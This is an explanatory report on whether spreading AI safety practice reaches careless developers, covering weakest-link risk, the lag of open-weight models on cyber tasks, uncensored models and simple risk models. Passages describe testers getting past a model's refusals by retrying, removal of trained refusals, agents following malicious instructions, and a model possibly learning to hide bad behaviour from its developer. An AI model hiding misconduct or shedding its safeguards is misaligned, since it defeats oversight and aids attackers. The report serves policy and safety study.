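# Does Spreading AI Safety Practice Reach the Least Careful Developers?

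## Why the least careful AI developer matters

Companies that build advanced AI models publish part of their safety work, such as tests for dangerous abilities, training methods that make a model decline harmful requests, and rules for deciding when a model is fit for release. They do so partly because they hope other companies will adopt it. Diffusion is the spread of a practice or capability from the developers who had it first to others, and for safety methods it is mostly voluntary.

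Suppose ten developers adopt a published safety method and an eleventh does not. How much safer this makes the world depends on how the harm occurs. If it comes in many small, separate amounts, as road deaths do from cars with poor brakes, and the eleventh developer is no bigger than the rest, then the method addresses most of the harm. But if a single model from the eleventh developer could cause a catastrophe, the ten adopters may have reduced the danger only a little. This is a weakest-link risk, meaning that its size depends on the least careful participant, whatever the others do.

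In this report, a developer is anyone who trains, modifies or releases an AI model, from a large company to one person with a graphics card. A frontier developer is a company training the most capable models of its time. The tail is the group of developers with the weakest safety practice, whether from carelessness, conviction or harmful intent.

### From training to release

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn one text into another. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it on specialised chips and adjusts the weights after each batch so that it predicts the next fragment of text slightly better. Further training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that carries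 out long jobs on a computer.

The developer then tests the model and decides whether and how to release it. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (a closed-weight model), or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model (an open-weight model).

Developers can apply safety practices at each of these steps. They can leave dangerous material out of the training text and add refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. Before release, they can test whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. They can protect the weights from theft, and they can delay or cancel a release. Once customers are using the model, developers can screen requests and answers with automatic filters,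 monitor accounts for abuse, ban users, fix weaknesses as people find them and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and bans, are its safeguards.

Most safeguards that apply after release depend on the developer holding the only copy of the model's weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who makes the weights public permanently loses the power to monitor use, control access and recall the model. Anyone can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on a private machine. Public weights retain their refusal training, but whoever holds them can often undo it with little effort. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it. When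 DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

The same permanence is a large part of why people want open-weight models. A user can run one without sending data to a supplier, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it because no company can alter it or switch it off. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. But open release also means that the least careful developers do not need the skill or money to train a capable model, because they can take one that somebody else trained and remove the safeguards.

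### Yudkowsky's argument and Critch's reply

The worry is older than any of these models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, stated it most starkly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

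If a careful group builds an AGI and makes it safe, other groups at roughly the same technical level will still have their own within months, and the safe system does nothing to make theirs safe. So the careful group would have to use its system to stop everyone else, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. Something gentler, such as a model that argues well about science on social media, would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source project from doing so a year later. But an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop the other groups, and one strong enough to stop them is safe only if its builders have already solved alignment, the problem of making a powerful system pursue the aims its builders intend. Yudkowsky thinks they will not solve it in the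 time available, which he had put at somewhere between three months and two years. He did not expect the later groups to be malicious, and thought many would go ahead because they found the project exciting or profitable and did not believe it would end badly.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that no weak and harmless act by one group would be enough, but denied that the change has to come from one group. He argued that several states and companies could each put part of a protective system in place. His example combines a much more secure internet with devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any machines that seem to be running a rogue AI. He also argued that a laboratory known to be planning to destroy its rivals' chips would frighten those rivals into racing harder. Yudkowsky replied beneath the essay,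 asking who would operate the devices and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He thought the proposal sounded milder than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. The objection is sound, since a system that shuts down other people's computers needs coercive power however many institutions share it. Critch claimed only that the shared route was safer and more practical to attempt, and did not predict that it would succeed.

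### Karnofsky's minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered a less bleak picture in 2022. He compared deploying powerful AI to a race through a minefield, where every runner wants to be in front, anyone who hurries may step on a mine, and one mine could kill all the runners. A cautious developer that drops out hands the lead to a less cautious one.

Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers and governments will always have enough combined power to contain the incautious ones, either by preventing the deployment of a dangerous system or by preventing a deployed system from causing a catastrophe. Sharing information is one of several ways to do this, and he would sort the information by what might happen if careless developers had it. He thinks developers should share safety techniques widely but not share code or weights at all. They should be more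 selective about demonstrating what the newest systems can do, because an impressive demonstration may warn some people of the danger and prompt others to race. Karnofsky concedes that the sorting will be hard, since the same finding may help people both build a system and make it safe.

Karnofsky did not expect sharing safety practices to be enough, even in favourable conditions. Even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, some of the many developers in the race could still skip the extra effort. So he added agreements to avoid races, international monitoring of dangerous projects, and the use of safe AI systems for defence.

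Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agree that one developer's care does not by itself protect anyone from another developer's system, and both want dangerous technical details kept close. They disagree about the value of partial success. Yudkowsky thinks a safety technique that ten developers adopt only delays disaster by some months, unless it also works on a system powerful enough to stop the eleventh. Karnofsky thinks the ten developers' systems can also help contain an unsafe one. If they are already finding and repairing security holes across the internet, an unsafe system of similar power will find fewer left to exploit, and it will have a harder time earning money or gaining allies in competition with them. The disagreement therefore depends on whether one unsafe system could overpower a world full of safe systems about as capable as itself. Neither writer had evidence that could settle this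 in 2022, and the answer may differ from one kind of attack to another.

### Misaligned systems and malicious users

Both arguments are mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend, against people's wishes. A developer's carelessness can also lead to catastrophe through misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm.

A developer whose system escapes its control loses along with everyone else, so it has a selfish reason to adopt a method that prevents this, if the method is cheap and the developer believes in the danger. Publishing the method can plausibly reach such a developer, but the developer may not believe in the danger until it is too late. As Karnofsky pointed out, training a model out of visible bad behaviour might teach it to hide that behaviour until nobody can stop the model, and a developer who sees only good conduct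 may conclude that this cheap safety measure was enough.

In cases of misuse, the person who matters most has the opposite incentive, because someone who wants help with an attack sees safeguards as an obstacle. Better refusal training won't stop an attacker who has the model's weights and can train the refusals away. The remaining options are to keep the most dangerous weights from attackers, catch the attackers, or protect their targets. Protecting targets has the major advantage of not depending on the developer. For example, a fixed flaw in a web browser stays fixed whichever model the attacker uses.

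### The lag between closed and open models

Protecting targets, monitoring, and making laws all take time. The time available depends on how soon a capability that a careful developer keeps behind safeguards appears in a model anyone can download. AISI calls this interval a preparation time for defenders, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate for cyberattack skills. It found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

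For each open-weight model, AISI found the earlier closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between the two releases. It used two sorts of test. One was a set of 70 separate hacking problems, which each model attempted five times. The problems ranged from exercises for people with some technical background to 8 problems for experts with ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

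The other sort of test used simulated computer networks, or cyber ranges, in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. On a range called The Last Ones, an attack on a company network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got on average about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was already seven months old and had never led the field. The figures of 4 and 7 therefore come largely from different tests, and the range between them is not a margin of error. The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised rates, a full-length run cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

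AISI considers the network result the weaker of the two, because it rests on few ranges and a model may stall from a lack of either hacking skill or persistence. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and probably underrated them slightly. The figures cover only cyber skills, and they measure the lag from public release. A frontier developer has its model for some time before then, so its head start is longer than the published lag.

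The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, placing its cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its general ability level with a model from December 2025. Soon afterwards, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. The first closed model to finish it, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done so three months earlier, in April. An attacker who can keep retrying may care more about that three-month gap than about the averages.

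A newer estimate, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined scores from several cybersecurity tests into one index. The leading open-weight model was by then Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described it as lacking meaningful safeguards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They put Mythos Preview at 165 and the best closed models of October at 171, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI counted from one release date to another, whereas the Epoch figure, as Mantell and Stewart present it, counts back from October 2026 and so grows every day until a better open-weight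 model appears. The difference between the two estimates therefore doesn't show that the gap is widening.

For general ability, the lag looks shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Closed models have also improved on cyber tasks. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into a better-defended network that had no deliberately planted route in, and they succeeded in every completed run. If the lag stays at about half a year, open-weight models will have that ability by the middle of 2027, but AISI cautioned that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

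A short lag matters only if the capability does serious damage once it is out, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, doubts that it has. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits his earlier claims that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trouble without creating a new kind. An attack takes more than a working exploit. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. By the time Lambert wrote the piece, on October 30, a wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks had made him nervous. He largely kept his view but allowed that "fine" might be the wrong word for the costly period of repair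 ahead. His evidence covers a few weeks of people misusing one model, which is too little to rule out slower or larger damage, and it doesn't address the misaligned systems that Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had in mind.

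## Who the least careful developers are

The damage a downloadable model does depends partly on who downloads it. A start-up with no safety specialist and a gang writing malware may both run a model without safeguards. A better published safety method could help the start-up, but the gang would remove any safeguard based on it.

Such cases differ in whether the developer knows the safe practice, whether it is willing to accept the expense, delay or lost users the practice may involve, and whether it can build or obtain a dangerous model. Information helps a developer that doesn't know the practice. If a developer is unwilling, the remedy depends on the reason. How much knowledge and willingness matter depends on capability, because a developer with no access to a dangerous model can be very careless without causing a catastrophe.

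### Small teams without the knowledge or staff

Many companies that put AI into their products are downstream developers, meaning they adjust a model that somebody else trained and build software around it. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 downstream developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86. They also classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

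The developers were worried about safety but did little about it early on. In the survey, 97 percent said it was very or extremely important to check the content of the data used to adjust a model, and 87 percent said the same of malicious use. Yet only 5 of the 18 interviewees described looking up information about a model's ethics and robustness, and only 3 described examining what was in the datasets. Fourteen tested their models for safety, though for some this meant asking a few randomly chosen questions and reading the answers. Eight relied on their model suppliers to have dealt with safety. One small team's protection for sensitive data was a verbal agreement that certain devices would not leave the office.

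In the survey, 83 percent agreed that a lack of people made safety work difficult, and 74 percent said the same about a lack of money and time. One interviewee said that "since we are a small company, we don't have a big budget". As many respondents reported difficulty with poor documentation of models and datasets as with a lack of people, and 79 percent had trouble working out what safety policies required of them. A published method will therefore help these teams most if it comes with clear instructions and needs no specialist. Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of specific actions for each stage of development and a light, automated certification.

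Actual practice may be worse than these figures suggest. The researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and interviewed the 13 who turned up, plus five from their own network. People who spend an hour discussing problems in their work may well be more conscientious than those who don't. The study also covers safety in a broad sense, mostly bias, privacy and wrong answers, and can't show how these teams would handle a model that could help with a catastrophic attack.

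At present, the least careful developers' failures mainly hurt their customers and the people their software makes decisions about. About half the incidents in the database involved unreliable models, and 31 percent involved people relying on software too much or using it for something it wasn't meant to do, such as deciding whom to dismiss. Because these are many separate harms, each team that improves its practice reduces the total.

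### Well-funded companies in a hurry

A rushed company need not be hostile to safety. It might talk about AI risk from time to time and employ ten people who are seriously worried about catastrophe. Those ten would have little influence and a few percent of the company's computing power. They could introduce only safety measures that require few resources and don't make their colleagues' work harder, because the company would drop any that did.

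Elon Musk's company xAI shows how quickly a developer can catch up with the leaders. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder, placed xAI's Grok 3 model close to OpenAI's strongest about a year after the team had started from scratch. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on a model's risks and tests that leading developers usually publish. The company claimed to have run its own evaluations but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Without the report, outsiders couldn't judge the tests, though its absence doesn't prove that they were poor.

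Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to prioritise safety. He says it fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). New Mexico makes a similar allegation about ignored warnings. In December 2026 it sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Both lawsuits give only the accusers' side.

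Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since Musk had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Haste may not be the whole explanation either. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports a former employee's claim that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, which would put xAI partly among the developers who oppose safeguards on principle. But the company can change. In September, Deutscher (2026) reported safety improvements to a newer model in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. They followed a global uproar over people using Grok to undress others digitally, so public pressure may have played a part, although the order of events doesn't prove it.

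Several Chinese developers are also well funded and have weak safeguards. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that they systematically underinvest in safeguards against hacking. He cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Remler is arguing that the Chinese state is a threat, and he attributes much of the danger to the political system, not to commercial haste. But his account also shows that these companies can afford safeguards when they are required to have them. China requires developers of public-facing AI products to register them and pass a security assessment before deployment, and their models must refuse to produce content that undermines state power.

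A safer method appeals to a company in a hurry if it is cheap and causes no delay. Otherwise, the company will need pressure from governments, customers or its own staff to adopt it. This kind of developer could also do the most harm, because it may build a system as capable as any in the world and could then lose control of it or let others misuse it.

### Developers who oppose safeguards on principle

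Some developers know how to train a model to refuse but think they shouldn't. One is Hartford, who builds uncensored models, which are open-weight models with their trained refusals deliberately removed. In *Uncensored Models*, he accepts that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but he gives four reasons against building refusals into models that people run for themselves.

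The open models Hartford was writing about were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up its refusals and, in his view, its American and liberal outlook. He thinks every country, religion and political party should be able to have a model that reflects its own values. He also argues that refusals obstruct legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderous character, and that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. Just as a car goes where its driver wants, he thinks a model on his own computer should answer his questions without arguing. Finally, he argues that anyone who wants to add their own values needs to start from a model that doesn't already have somebody else's. He told 404 Media that he isn't against alignment, but wants each organisation offering a service to choose its own, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could have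 different versions.

Nous Research, a company that modifies open-weight models, similarly wants models to adapt to individual users and complains that closed ones impose "an authority's form of morality". *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the company's Hermes 4 models in which fewer refusals generally earned a better score, but refusing counted as the right answer in three categories of request.

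Another argument is that restricting access to models concentrates power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, points out that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or an AI model, will never cause harm, so the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to withhold it from the public and offer a restricted service instead. The companies that own the models would still have full access. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard expects this gap in access to give a few companies more power than any state, and to drive everyone else to steal the weights or train their own. He would regulate dangerous uses, protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and let many people use the best models for defence. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people can't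 inspect, adapt or control the systems they depend on. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the developer of a popular tool for removing refusals gives a similar reason: if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever.

The arguments from culture and ownership are convincing for novels and politics, where a bad answer does limited damage, but they weaken as the possible damage grows. Nearly everyone who asks about a weapon is merely curious, but that matters little if one exception in a million could kill thousands. Howard responds that he expects defenders to outnumber attackers and to have the same tools. That is plausible for software, where one repair can protect every user, but less so for biology. He admits that if cheap DNA printers could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing all of them would be "a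 big job", though he thinks it would still be easier than controlling the world's computers.

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, want to take safety seriously while many groups continue to innovate, rather than choose between a few dominant companies and powerful open models without adequate oversight. But even developers who share that aim may disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

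Making refusal training cheaper won't persuade developers who object to the refusals themselves. Evidence that a particular capability could kill large numbers of people might persuade them, since some already make exceptions. They may also accept safeguards outside the model, such as a service provider's filters and rules. Otherwise, restraining them would take a ban or a host that refuses to carry their models, and the tool's developer is already working to keep the tool available if hosts remove the models people make with it. These developers mostly adapt other people's models, so the harm they can enable is roughly limited to what the best open-weight model could enable once it stops refusing.

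### Criminals and hostile states

Criminals seldom need to train a model themselves. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how uncensored models get from public websites into illicit services. Starting with 1,218 known examples, they followed the connections between models and training data on Hugging Face and identified more than 11,000, including some that never had safeguards to remove. When they tested a sample with 55 harmful requests, the 84 uncensored models answered 69 percent on average, compared with 23 percent for 22 models with safeguards.

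To find out who was using these models, the researchers examined 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services. They could confirm that 52 ran on models from their list:

| Service offered | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Sexual or otherwise explicit role-play | 37 |
| Uncensored chat | 15 |
| Help with hacking or malicious code | 10 |
| Explicit stories | 8 |

Some applications offered more than one service. The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty of the 32 promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale.

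Most of this activity is far from a catastrophic attack. Some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children, which is a grave harm, but Lin and colleagues also class explicit role-play between adults as malicious. The 32 listings don't show whether the models made any attack succeed, or how many criminals use such models, since someone who downloads one and works alone doesn't advertise it. The evidence on extremists is similarly thin. Michigan Public cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building.

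States have more skill and money. Remler describes a case that Anthropic reported, in which a probably Chinese group used Anthropic's model to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using its service and not running an open-weight model privately. Remler expects hackers from Russia, Iran and North Korea to benefit, as well as criminals and terrorists.

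Publishing better safety methods does not change these users' aims, and a new prohibition adds little when their conduct is already a crime. Developers' licence terms also have limited effect, since 25 of the 52 web applications were commercial services using models whose licences forbid commercial use. Denying access to the most dangerous models is the only measure aimed at the developer that could work, and a state able to train its own model can get around it.

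These developers could do more harm as their models become more capable. In June 2026 Remler judged that Chinese models could contribute to individual stages of a cyberattack, and thought they might soon do much more. Soon afterwards, Kimi K3 carried out one complete attack on a simulated network.

### Hobbyists who modify other people's models

Many people who remove a model's refusals have no criminal purpose and may have no cause to defend. They want to see whether they can do it, to write erotica, or to have an assistant that doesn't lecture them. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications using uncensored models on the code-sharing site GitHub and judged only 14 of them malicious. The others included document processors and voice assistants. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, also to chart this activity.

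Removing a model's refusals no longer takes much skill. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells safety testing, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but he also sees legitimate uses for models with their refusals removed, including cybersecurity research. Police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

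A hobbyist who removes refusals on purpose knows that they exist, so an explanation of refusal training will change little. A small inconvenience might stop someone who is only curious, and a host's rules might discourage someone who wants others to download the result. But a single upload can supply everyone else, so a hobbyist who would never commit a crime can save a criminal the work of removing the safeguards. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face were also available on other hosting sites, and the forum listings recommended 60 of them by name.

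### Care and capability

The table below sorts developers by how careful and how capable they are. Nobody has counted developers this way, so "crowded" and "nearly empty" are rough judgements.

| | No dangerous model | Runs or modifies a capable downloaded model | Trains models near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies safe practice** | Crowded: firms using AI for narrow tasks | Some: safety and security researchers | A few companies, to varying degrees |
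| **Willing, but lacks knowledge or staff** | Crowded: small software teams | Filling up as the same teams adopt better models | Nearly empty: a company that can pay for training can pay for staff |
| **Puts speed first** | Many young companies | Some companies building on open-weight models | A few companies, with very large potential harm |
| **Rejects or ignores safeguards** | Crowded: hobbyists with small models | Growing: makers of uncensored models | Nearly empty, unless the former xAI employee is right |
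| **Intends harm** | Most criminals and extremists | Few known cases, but hard to observe | Nearly empty of criminals, though a hostile state could enter |

A developer once needed a great deal of money to move from the left column of the table to the right. In 2023, Howard estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million. A developer that downloads such a model moves from the left column to the middle without becoming any more careful.

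Hardware still slows some of them down. Zhipu's GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, has 744 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need 744 gigabytes of memory, so the $400 laptop can run only much smaller models. Someone without a suitable machine can rent one, but the rental company then has a chance to notice what the customer is doing.

Developers in the middle column also become more capable without doing any research of their own. A criminal using an older model can replace it with a newer one and keep the rest of the software. Whenever a company near the frontier publishes a model's weights, it gives careful security researchers and criminals the same improvement.

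## How total risk depends on the worst developer

How much careless and hostile developers matter depends on how the effects of many developers' care combine. Economists have studied this problem for public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for how individual contributions determine a shared result.

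Under the first rule, the result is the sum of all contributions, as when several people push a stalled car. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution. A convoy travels only as fast as its slowest ship, so better engines on the other ships don't speed it up. Under the best-shot rule, the result is the largest contribution, as in a quiz team that needs only one member who knows the answer.

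In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' combined effort. If attackers climb over the lowest stretch, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. Varian adds that many real systems mix the three.

A simple probability model shows that the danger from a group of AI developers need not exactly follow either the sum rule or the weakest-link rule.

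### Adding up separate risks

Suppose that each developer has some chance of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years, and that these chances are independent, so that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world avoids catastrophe only if every developer does. If the developers' individual risks are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

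1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The figures in this section's examples are invented for illustration. If nine careful developers each have a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe and one careless developer has a 20% risk, the chance that all ten avoid catastrophe is 0.99⁹ × 0.80, or about 73.1%, so the total risk is about 26.9%. If a new safety method halves the risk from each of the nine careful developers, the total falls to 23.5%. If it halves only the careless developer's risk, the total falls to 17.8%.

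With a hundred careful developers in place of nine, the result reverses. The total risk starts at 70.7%. Halving each careful developer's risk lowers it to 51.5%, while halving the careless developer's risk lowers it only to 67.1%.

| What changes | 9 careful developers, 1 careless | 100 careful developers, 1 careless |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.9% | 70.7% |
| Each careful developer halves its risk | 23.5% | 51.5% |
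| The careless developer halves its risk | 17.8% | 67.1% |
| Each careful developer eliminates its risk | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| The careless developer eliminates its risk | 8.6% | 63.4% |

Small independent risks roughly add up, which explains the reversal. Nine developers at 1% contribute about 9 percentage points, less than the careless developer's 20, but a hundred contribute far more than 20. With these figures, halving the careful developers' risks becomes the better choice once there are 24 of them. Halving the careless developer's risk is therefore better only when the careful developers are few enough or safe enough. If each of the hundred careful developers had a risk of 0.1%, the total would be 27.6%. Halving all of their risks would lower it to 23.9%, while halving the careless developer's risk would lower it to 18.6%.

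Removing one percentage point of risk from any developer lowers the total by about the same amount. In the example with ten developers, cutting one careful developer's risk from 1% to zero lowers the total by 0.74 points, and cutting the careless developer's from 20% to 19% lowers it by 0.91 points. The careless developer matters more because it has more risk to remove. A method that reaches only careful developers can never bring the total below 20%.

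The number of developers matters too. Adding ten careful developers at 1% each would raise the total from 26.9% to 33.9%. Under a strict weakest-link rule, newcomers would add risk only if they were worse than the worst existing developer, although a larger group is more likely to include such a developer. One way to have fewer developers would be to merge the Western efforts to build AGI into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. A merger of leading companies also wouldn't affect the many people who modify downloaded models.

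### When developers fail for the same reason

The independence assumption fails if a single cause can make several developers fail together. In the extreme case, the model becomes a pure weakest-link problem, in which the careless developer fails whenever any careful one does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then the careless developer's own risk, 20%, whether there are nine careful developers or a hundred. Halving that risk would halve the total, but the total would stay the same if only the careful developers halved theirs.

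Shared components are one possible cause. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, quotes a warning that AI agents built partly from the same components could have the same vulnerabilities. The review found only six papers that connected the two fields on the safety of many AI systems together, so there is little evidence of how strong the effect is. Shared components also matter when counting developers, because models adapted from the same parent tend to share its abilities and flaws. The more than 11,000 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified should therefore not be counted as 11,000 independent chances of catastrophe.

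A widely used safety method can also cause many developers to fail together. Suppose the nine careful developers all adopt one method, and each has a 0.5% risk left, entirely from the same hidden flaw in it. The chance that any of the nine fails is then 0.5%, compared with 4.4% if their remaining risks were independent. But if the flaw causes a failure, all nine fail at once, and none has the safe system that Karnofsky hoped careful developers would use to contain the damage.

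Within a single developer, shared causes of failure are harmful because they make safety techniques more likely to fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where one working technique is enough to prevent disaster. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together. They also compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques could fail in the same conditions.

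One of those conditions is that a developer can't or won't bear the "safety tax", the money or performance it would give up to make a system safe. A developer that refuses to accept this loss may skip all ten techniques for the same reason.

### Weighing risks by capability

The formula gives the chance of a catastrophe but not its size. We can include the size by multiplying each developer's risk by the harm its failure would cause and adding the results. Suppose a careless developer with a weak model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and each of nine careful frontier developers has a 1% chance of causing one that kills a million. The careless developer's expected toll is 200 deaths, and each frontier developer's is 10,000. Halving one frontier developer's risk would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, 25 times as many as eliminating the careless developer's risk.

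If the careless developer downloads a model that could kill a million people, the expected deaths from that developer rise to 200,000, more than twice the 90,000 expected from the nine frontier developers combined.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, uses a related model in his Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). In his model, the chance of extinction rises with the world's stock of dangerous capability and falls with its capacity for defence. He also argues that extinction differs in kind from other disasters because nobody survives to rebuild. Measuring risk by expected deaths therefore understates the importance of the few developers whose systems could cause extinction.

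### When the careless developer is behind

In the examples so far, the careless developer is dangerous from the first day. In reality, it may have to wait about half a year for a capable open-weight model.

A delay of that length changes little by itself. If the careless developer's risk builds up at a steady rate over ten years but starts six months late, its 20% becomes about 19.1%, and the total falls from 26.9% to 26.1%. The delay reduces risk much more if other people use it to prepare. If six months of repairs to vulnerable software removed half of the careless developer's risk, the total would fall to 17.8%, the same as if the developer had halved its own risk.

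Whether a careless developer is behind would matter far more if the first developer to succeed settled the outcome for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a race model in which each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Greater safety slows a competitor down. The race ends when one competitor wins, and the danger depends on the winner's safety. In this model, a careless developer adds no risk directly if it has no chance of winning, but it could be responsible for nearly all the risk if it leads.

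That model applies only if the race ends. If other groups follow within months, as Yudkowsky expects, the slower developers' care affects total risk again. The examples also hold each developer's care fixed, but developers respond to one another. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that market structure and available resources affect how firms trade safety for speed.

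### Defences supplied by the best developer

A careful developer can reduce the risk from other developers' models by supplying a defence that works regardless of who built the dangerous model. Suppose such a defence prevents half of the catastrophes that each of the ten developers would otherwise cause. The total risk then falls from 26.9% to 14.0%, a larger reduction than halving the careless developer's risk alone would achieve. With a hundred careful developers, the total risk falls from 70.7% to 45.5%.

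Finding a defence may be a best-shot problem, since one skilled team can discover a flaw in a program and write the repair. Putting the defence to use often isn't, because each computer remains open to attack until its owner installs the repair. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analyse contests in which a defending group is only as strong as its weakest member and an attacking group is as strong as its best. A company network can resemble the defending group if one neglected machine gives an intruder access to the rest.

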